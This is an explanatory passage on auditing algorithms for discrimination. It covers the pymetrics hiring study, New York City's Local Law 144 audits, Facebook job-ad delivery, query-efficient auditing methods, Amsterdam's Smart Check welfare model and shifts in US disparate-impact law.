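Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance would produce a gap that large in either direction only about 5% of the time. In the example z is 1.6, so the auditor could not rule out chance. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, z would be 5.1.

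An auditor who runs this test on hundreds of jobs will get some false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction reduces them by ranking the results from strongest to weakest and setting a stricter standard for higher ranks. With 100 jobs, the result at rank ten must be one that chance would produce at most 0.5% of the time (10/100 × 5%). The auditor finds the lowest-ranked job that meets its standard and flags it along with every job above it. On average, no more than 5% of the flagged jobs should then be false alarms.

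The audit report should state which decisions the auditor counted, over what period, and how many applicants are missing from the figures. If there is a gap, someone still has to look for the cause, change the tool or how the employer uses it, and measure again.

### Internal, commissioned and independent audits

In an internal audit, a company tests its own system. It has full access and can fix problems before anyone applies, but it can also keep bad results to itself.

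In a commissioned audit, the company pays an outsider to audit its system. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, accept such audits if there are strong safeguards against conflicts of interest, such as forbidding auditors to sell the company other services, making them legally liable for false assurances, and letting the government choose them. Their model is the financial audit, which companies also pay for. Lam and colleagues are all affiliated with BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, so they have an interest in the view that a paid auditor can be independent.

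They also distinguish between auditors who test a system themselves and auditors who check the company's own tests. They favor checking, partly because people who ran the tests may find it hard to judge their own work, but they acknowledge that direct testing protects better against auditors who approve whatever the company hands them.

In the strictest sense, an independent audit is done by someone the company did not choose or pay, such as a regulator, a university researcher or the newsroom that investigated Rotterdam's welfare model.

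pymetrics has been through all three. Its own researchers compared selection rates across all its applicants and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. It also funded a study by outside researchers, who inspected seven of its models and found that the training process had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Finally, it gave its records to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), who in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found adverse impact in dozens of positions. Their agreement let pymetrics review the paper for 30 days and remove confidential company information, but not change or block the findings. Even this study depended on the vendor's willingness to share its data, and the researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing so.

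### How pymetrics screened applicants

The records cover December 2018 to December 2022 and contain 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning ability. pymetrics kept the results for 330 days and reused them if the person applied for another position.

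For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model therefore measured how closely applicants played the games like existing staff, not necessarily how well they would do the job. It gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as equivalent to rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read.

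### What pooling the results hides

Across all positions, the tools recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people. The impact ratio is 0.90, comfortably above 0.8, which agrees with the vendor's own study. But pooled figures can hide large gaps in individual jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the research for general readers, imagines a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The following invented figures show how this can happen even if the tool treats both groups equally in the warehouse:

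| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 180 of 300 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 260 of 400 (65%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 0.93 |

For finance jobs, the tool recommends white applicants one and a half times as often as Black applicants. In the pooled figures, Black applicants seem to do slightly better, because most of them applied for warehouse jobs, where the tool recommends nearly everyone.

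Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They excluded positions where too few applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
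|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Black people applied disproportionately to the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. If the tools had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions as often as they did the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. Without the correction for multiple tests, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would have been 17.6%. Gaps between the sexes were much rarer, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one.

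These gaps appeared even though the games included no questions about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. The study does not establish why the gaps remained. The people who applied for a position may have differed from those on whom pymetrics had tested the model. If so, checking a tool before it is used cannot replace counting its actual decisions.

### The same people rejected repeatedly

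Comparing groups also misses what happens when the same vendor screens a person repeatedly. Among people who applied to four positions, the tools rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions had been independent and each position had a 41.8% rejection rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations. Some employers shared a model, so an applicant who failed at one automatically failed at the other.

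For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if each company had decided independently. These companies used a mix of methods and probably different vendors, which suggests that relying on one vendor makes rejections more alike.

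The researchers then had pymetrics run 939 real applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, people would have had to apply to 25 positions similar to those they had chosen, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### Limits of the pymetrics study

Only 40% of applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the positions with adverse impact, because they could not test positions with too little data. The applicants who reported their race may also differ from those who did not, which could make the percentages too high or too low. The data end in 2022, when another company acquired pymetrics, and come from a tool based on games, so they are of little use for judging the language models that some employers now use to read résumés.

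Adverse impact also does not prove illegal discrimination. The researchers did not know how well applicants would have done the job, whether the employers could have used a less discriminatory alternative, or whom the employers finally hired. Stanford HAI goes too far when it says the tools "increase racial bias", because the study did not compare them with what the same employers' recruiters would have decided on their own.

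### New York City's Local Law 144

Results like these seldom reach the public unless a vendor cooperates. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Violations can cost an employer $500 to $1,500 a day.

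The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Publicity, applicants' choices and the threat of lawsuits under other laws are meant to push employers toward fairer tools.

The law is also limited to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

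*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) measured how employers responded to the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. They could not conclude that the rest had broken the law, since an employer with no report might not use a covered tool, a situation they call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted mostly of companies that recruit Cornell University graduates, so other employers may behave differently.

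The audits that employers did publish probably show better results than audits overall. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a related study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. That may be a rational choice, because a published low ratio can serve as evidence in a discrimination suit, which could cost far more than the city's fines.

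### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted any. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count of nine in 386, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios, and one low ratio puts an audit in the 53%. All the low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex.

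The law's rules allow practices that make audit results hard to interpret. An auditor may pool data from different jobs and different employers that use the same tool. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's official example seems to combine all the data into one set of figures, the same calculation that made pymetrics look acceptable. An employer can also post an audit that includes little or no data from its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers and often could not tell how much of the data came from each employer.

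Auditors may use test data if there are not enough real decisions, and 16 percent of the reports did. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and in another, every group had the same selection rate. Figures like these don't show how a tool treats real applicants.

Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some of them, and in several it was unknown for most. To see how much this could matter, suppose an auditor knows of 100 Black applicants, of whom the tool selected 50, and the race of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be somewhere between

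50 / (100 + 50) = 33% and (50 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 67%

depending on how many of the 50 the tool had selected. If the most selected group had a rate of 60%, the reported impact ratio would be 0.83, but the true figure could be as low as 0.56. Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the audits that disclosed how much data was missing and found that 70% of the impact ratios could really be below 0.8. It is unlikely that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group, as the researchers acknowledge. When they assumed instead that those people were divided among the groups like everyone else, the share fell to 28%. These are possibilities, not estimates of how many tools fail, but they mean that a published ratio slightly above 0.8 is weak evidence that a tool passes.

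Cen and Alur point out that the law leaves auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also exclude data from certain periods if they disclose the exclusion. Two competent auditors could follow the rules and report different ratios for the same tool.

### Enforcement of the New York law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. When the staff called the city's information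 line with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and asking companies to demonstrate their tools. In 2026 it got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city's strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

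Stronger enforcement could lead to more published audits and fewer obvious violations. Employers could still publish pooled figures, which the rules permit, and no one would have to fix a tool with a low ratio.

### Who sees a job advertisement on Facebook

A gap can also arise before anyone applies. An advertiser on Facebook pays to reach a broad audience, and the platform's software decides who in that audience sees the ad. People who never see a vacancy do not appear in any employer's records, so an audit of the hiring tool would miss them.

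The campaign group Global Witness tested how Facebook delivers job ads by buying ads in several countries. It asked Facebook to show them to adults without specifying men or women, then checked the platform's figures on who had seen them. In results published in 2023, women made up 93% of the people in France who saw an ad for a preschool teacher, 25% for a pilot and 6% for a mechanic. In the Netherlands, they made up 96% for a receptionist and 4% for a mechanic. If equal numbers of French men and women had been available to see the mechanic ad, the impact ratio for women would have been 6 / 94, or 0.06.

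Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that it did not let advertisers target job ads by gender. Global Witness had followed this rule about inputs in its tests by not targeting either sex. The gap came from how the platform distributed the ads. Outsiders could not tell how far the distribution reflected users' own past clicks or other information, because they could not inspect the software.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated on the basis of sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion, calling the system indirectly discriminatory. Neither ruling is binding, and Meta disputed the French one. Both complaints succeeded without access to the model, which shows that a test of outcomes can be enough to support a finding of discrimination. Finding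 the cause and fixing it would probably require Meta's help.

### Estimating a gap from few queries

Some auditors have neither a vendor's records nor figures from an advertising platform. They can only submit test cases and see the answers, and each query may cost money or count toward a limit. Statisticians have developed ways to audit with as few queries as possible.

One way is to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the method of Pitsiorlas and colleagues, a regulator sets the largest gap it will tolerate, and the auditor submits cases one at a time. After each answer, the auditor finds the pair of selection rates within the permitted gap that best fits the answers so far, and the best-fitting pair outside it, and calculates how much more likely the answers are under one than under the other:

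Λ = log(likelihood of the best violating pair / likelihood of the best compliant pair)

If Λ rises above an upper limit, the auditor reports a violation. If it falls below a lower limit, the auditor reports compliance. Otherwise the auditor continues until the queries run out.

Suppose the permitted gap in selection rates is 10 percentage points and the auditor has submitted 50 cases from each group. If the tool selected 40 people from group A and 20 from group B, the results are about 140 times as likely under the best-fitting pair of rates whose gap exceeds the limit as under the best-fitting pair within it, so the auditor could reasonably stop. If it selected 33 and 27, the observed gap is 12 points, but the ratio is only about 1.02, which is almost no evidence either way. Audits of tools close to the limit therefore often end without a conclusion. Tests of equal opportunity also tend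 to take more queries, because the auditor can use only cases in which the person is known to be qualified.

Auditors can also choose informative cases. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose learning only how the model's treatment of one group compares with its treatment of another, rather than reconstructing the whole model from its answers, which takes many queries and gives the auditor a copy of the vendor's product. The auditor starts with a pool of cases that resembles the real applicants and picks those whose answers will reveal most about the gap between the two groups. The method also identifies the kinds of people for whom the gap is largest, which a single ratio does not show.

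The cases need to come from a realistic pool because the size of the gap depends on who applies, as in Gillis's test for lenders. A vendor might also notice that it is under audit and give fairer answers than usual. Ajarra and Basu describe a version of their method that can still estimate the gap if the vendor falsifies some answers, as long as each answer is less than 50% likely to be false.

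## Amsterdam's welfare model, which combined all three approaches

Auditors usually examine a system after it is finished, but Amsterdam's city government tried to make Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation, fair from the start. It restricted the model's inputs, chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and set a target for the results. It also gave journalists unusual access to the system. The city ended the project in November 2023, after a pilot in which groups again fared unequally.

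A caseworker in Amsterdam checks every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city aimed to keep applicants from falling into debt by having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

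Employees, rather than the model, decided the outcome of flagged applications. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, describes a procedure in which one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision.

### Fifteen inputs and a readable formula

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes.

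The model was an explainable boosting machine. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, presented the first software for building one. It adds up a separate contribution from each input:

total = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, and each f is a curve that gives the points for every possible value of one input. For a yes-or-no prediction, the model converts the total into a probability:

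probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The training algorithm learns the curves one input at a time. It fits a small decision tree to the first input, then fits another to the second input to predict the remaining errors, and so on. It repeats this cycle, sometimes thousands of times, and changes the model only slightly at each step so that the order of the inputs hardly matters. It then combines each input's trees into a single curve. Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) describes displaying these terms as heatmaps.

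Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting value is −0.4 and an applicant gets 0.5 for her assets, 0.3 for having had several addresses and −0.1 for her benefit history. The total is 0.3, which gives a probability of 57%. Smart Check flagged applications with a probability above 56%, so it would flag hers. Without the 0.3 for her addresses, the probability would be 50% and Smart Check would not flag her application.

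These contributions are the model's actual calculation, not an approximation made afterward, so they avoid Rudin's main objection to explaining complicated models. However, the model can't learn patterns that depend on many inputs at once, as *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) points out. This limitation may not reduce accuracy much. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which explainable boosting machines performed about as well as complicated boosted trees.

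The city could read the formula, but could not tell from it how the model would affect different groups. An inspector could see how much a third address added to the score, but not whether migrants had more addresses than other applicants. To find that out, the city needed data on nationality, which it had kept out of the inputs.

### What welfare recipients said

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to the use of year of birth as an input because it thought treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform, the council also thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and it wanted more democratic control over such systems.

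The city removed age and reduced the number of inputs, but in March 2022 the council still called for an end to the project, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, told reporters, "We distrusted it from the start." Other reviewers, including the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, approved the project, and the city went ahead.

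The council's advice therefore changed the rules but not the decision to build the model. The council objected to the city scoring applicants this way at all, and a better fairness measure would not have answered that objection.

### The chosen target and the first results

The city wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly, so it aimed for the model to wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group. It considered comparing the share of each group's flags that were wrong, but decided that this focused too much on the model's efficiency and too little on the harm to vulnerable groups.

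In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators reviewed the results, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group with the better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Dutch |
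| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Non-Dutch |

Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, including 137 who had given no good reason for an investigation. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, including 177 wrongly. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off. But flags on non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be correct, so a supporter of predictive parity would have considered the model too hard on Dutch applicants.

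The measures conflict because the recorded base rates differ. For each group, the share wrongly flagged divided by the false positive rate gives the share whose applications did not merit investigation. This was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others, so the recorded base rates were 47% and 60%. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the welfare population, so the percentages in the table describe this test, not everyone who applies.

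The city's target equalizes wrongful flags as a share of everyone in each group, so it also allows applicants who have done nothing to merit investigation to face a higher risk in one group than in the other. Many people would consider that unfair. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 out of 1,000 people in each group, it would have flagged 26% of such applicants among the Dutch (137 of 530) and 34% among the non-Dutch (137 of 403).

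The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city checked its caseworkers too, which developers rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Reweighting the training data

The city responded by reweighting the training records. Among past cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. The city used nationality to set these weights, but the finished model still did not use it.

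In testing, the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents, whom the original model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse by comparison, and the city had not tested for bias against parents.

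Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the model for migrants as a whole could still leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighborhoods. He also warned that such biases would be hard to detect.

### Whether one gap had to grow

The impossibility results rule out meeting certain fairness measures all at once, but do not show that narrowing one gap must widen another. Lighthouse Reports overstates them, as is common, by comparing Amsterdam's difficulty to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

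Three of the measures in the table are in fact closely connected:

share of group wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

If a model flagged 350 of every 1,000 people in each group and 40% of each group's flags were wrong, it would wrongly flag 140 people per group, and all three measures would be equal. With the base rates from Amsterdam's test, the false positive rate would be 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for the others. That gap would be about half the original 18 points, but it can't close completely while the other three measures stay equal, unless the model makes no false positives. Every gap in the table would be smaller than in the city's first model.

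With this improvement, the model would find only 210 applications that merited investigation among every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, down from 354. The city might have rejected that trade-off, and it might not have found a lawful way to achieve it. But the growing gap in wrong flags resulted from this particular correction and was not mathematically inevitable.

### The 2023 pilot

The city tested the reweighted model on real applicants for several months in 2023. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

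The bias reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often. Investigations mostly increased, although the city had wanted fewer. They were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

The platform openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favorable account of the city's final evaluation. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the city could not determine whether the model discriminated. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the model's decisions with caseworkers' decisions on the same applications. Any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers is therefore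 uncertain.

### Possible causes

One weakness was the labels used to train the model. It learned to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted its staff had to judge subjectively, so it could have learned their prejudices. The fairness tests relied on similar judgments, so they could have missed this bias or even shown a gap between groups that did not exist.

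The training data also came from about 3,400 past investigations, not from a random sample of applicants. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) notes that if investigators check one group more often, they find more violations in it, which gives a distorted picture of that group. Reweighting can change how much each record counts, but it can't add records of people who were never investigated.

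More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy". Suppose the true figures were 50% in the training data and 7% among new applicants, and nothing else differed. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. Adjusting for the lower base rate gives

1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

which is a probability of only about 9%. The threshold of 0.56 would then have been far too low. This could explain why the model flagged too many people, and the city could have fixed it by raising the threshold. It does not readily explain why the bias changed direction.

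Chance may have contributed to that. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22%. The test described earlier for hiring audits gives z = 1.4, below the usual standard of 1.96. If the numbers were 160 and 195, the difference would still be about 22%, but z would be 2.1, just above the standard. The 22% figure alone therefore can't show whether the model had a lasting bias against women.

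European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records with the journalists, so they sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but the city could not exactly reproduce its split of the data into training and test sets or its published results for the reweighted model.

With one pilot and several possible causes, nobody can say which mattered most. The case shows that a model can meet its target on past applications and miss it on new ones, even when it uses no protected characteristics and its developers can read the formula. It does not prove that a fair welfare model is impossible or that caseworkers are fairer.

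### What the city and its critics concluded

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about one more year to test and improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

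De Zwart had recommended closing it. He thought the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it. He suggested that the city instead look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Weerts is less opposed to such systems in principle, but told the university magazine Cursor (*Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*) that preventing fraud might be a better use of money than building and maintaining them properly.

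Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that closing it was also a choice, because the city returned to caseworkers whose decisions it had itself found to be biased. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local court of audit a month before the closure, the city had rejected a general ban on algorithms and agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms.

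In 2024 Groot Wassink told the council that the city would try adding random checks to the checks that staff start on suspicion (Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*). The purpose was to measure bias in enforcement by people. Random checks would also show how often each group's applications contain errors, which the records used to train Smart Check could not show.

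## What the law requires and who chooses the values

No law specified which errors Amsterdam's officials should equalize, so they chose a measure themselves. Most organizations that automate decisions are in a similar position. US and European laws forbid discrimination, restrict some inputs and require some explanations, but they seldom name a fairness measure or define an acceptable gap. US officials and courts also disagree about whether employers and lenders should be liable for unequal results they did not intend.

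### Disparate impact in employment

The doctrine of disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that intent didn't matter. Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026).

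A guide by the National Women's Law Center (2026) explains that a disparate impact claim has had three steps since 1991. First, the worker identifies a practice that causes a disparate impact. The employer then has to justify the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that there was a less discriminatory alternative.

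In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate impact claims. According to Reed Smith's *DOJ Shifts Stance on Disparate Impact*, the order rejects the doctrine for creating a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. This overstates the legal effect of a gap in outcomes, which only requires the employer to justify its practice. It is fairer as a complaint about cost, since justifying a practice can take an expensive study.

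The government went further on June 9, 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. The opinion keeps the three steps but makes disparate-impact claims much harder to win.

| Question | EEOC's 1978 guidelines or the usual account | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
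|---|---|---|
| Does the practice serve the business? | The employer normally needs a study showing that it predicts or measures job performance | A rational link to a valid purpose is enough, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related unless shown otherwise |
| What caused the gap? | The employer has to find which part of its process is responsible | The worker has to identify the practice and prove that it caused the gap |
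| Is there a better alternative? | One that would meet the employer's needs | One that is equally effective, including its cost, with debatable cases going to the employer |

The change in the first row matters most for automated hiring. A tool like the one from pymetrics, which compares applicants with existing staff, does not necessarily identify people who will do the job well. The guidelines required an employer whose tool had an adverse impact to have evidence that it identified such people, but under the new reading, a plausible reason for using the tool would probably be enough.

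The last row affects the search for less discriminatory alternatives. Suppose a tool selects 100 people, of whom 80 do the job well, and another version selects 79 good workers but halves the gap between groups. A court could decide that the second version still meets the employer's needs. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the worker would lose because the second version selects one fewer good worker. The worker could still win with a version that narrows the gap and still selects 80 good workers. Hays and colleagues' retraining experiments suggest that such versions often exist, though they are hard to find without the employer's data.

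Identifying the practice is also difficult when a model combines many inputs. Under Title VII, if a worker shows that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. A worker might therefore be able to challenge a model without proving which of its inputs caused the gap.

The opinion did not change the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that it binds only the EEOC, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* notes that private claims remain available unless courts decide otherwise. But the EEOC has acted on it. Ogletree Deakins reports that in July the agency withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. According to TrustList, it voted 2–1 on December 8 to rescind the standards that include the four-fifths rule. The National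 Law Review reports that the agency had earlier planned for the rescission to take effect in January 2027 without changing how other agencies apply those standards.

Employers now have to decide whether to keep testing for gaps between groups. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate impact theory, and that the memo complicates employers' decision. An employer that stops testing won't know about a gap until an applicant sues over it. If it continues, it will have records of the gap, and a court could ask it to explain the gap.

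### Whether an outcome target is itself discrimination

The opinion rests on a serious argument against setting targets for outcomes at all. If an employer is liable whenever its results differ by race, the easiest way to avoid liability is to even them out by taking race into account. The Office of Legal Counsel considers this pressure unconstitutional, because the government may not push others into discrimination that it could not practice itself. In its view, even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance.

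Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to choose firefighters for promotion, and white candidates did best. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and the firefighters who had passed the exam sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them in 2009 because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking that it would have lost a disparate impact suit.

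Defenders of the doctrine answer that it never required equal numbers. They say an employer can keep a good test, however large the gap between groups, and that the doctrine only stops employers from excluding people for no good reason. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in the Justice Department's announcement that the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance". Defenders reply that the guidelines asked employers to show that their tests were related to performance, and that the requirements the court struck down in Griggs were unrelated to it.

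The Office of Legal Counsel notes that the company in that case had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. It concludes that disparate impact should be used to expose practices that are probably intentional discrimination, and cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court took a similar approach to voting rights. Defenders of disparate impact can use the same facts to argue against requiring proof of intent, because the trial court heard the evidence and found no discriminatory intent. Intent is even harder to prove when a learning algorithm finds a harmful pattern that nobody at a company knew about.

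How strong the objection is also depends on how a developer pursues the target, and it is clearest when the developer sets separate thresholds for different groups. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs based on race or sex. An employer therefore can't use the group-specific thresholds that Hardt, Price and Srebro studied in lending, even if they would equalize its error rates.

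The law is less clear about choosing between finished models. Suppose an employer has 100 vacancies and two models that are equally good at finding capable workers. With the first, 70 jobs go to group A and 30 to group B. With the second, the split is 65 and 35. Each model applies the same formula to everyone, but if the employer picks the second because of its split, five fewer people in group A get jobs as a result. Lending differs because a lender can approve more people in one group without refusing anyone in the other.

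In *Ricci* the Supreme Court said that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. That supports choosing the second model before anyone applies. The Office of Legal Counsel's view of motive weighs against that choice, but under the third step in its opinion, refusing to adopt the second model would be a sign of intentional discrimination. An employer that took the whole opinion literally could be at fault for either choice.

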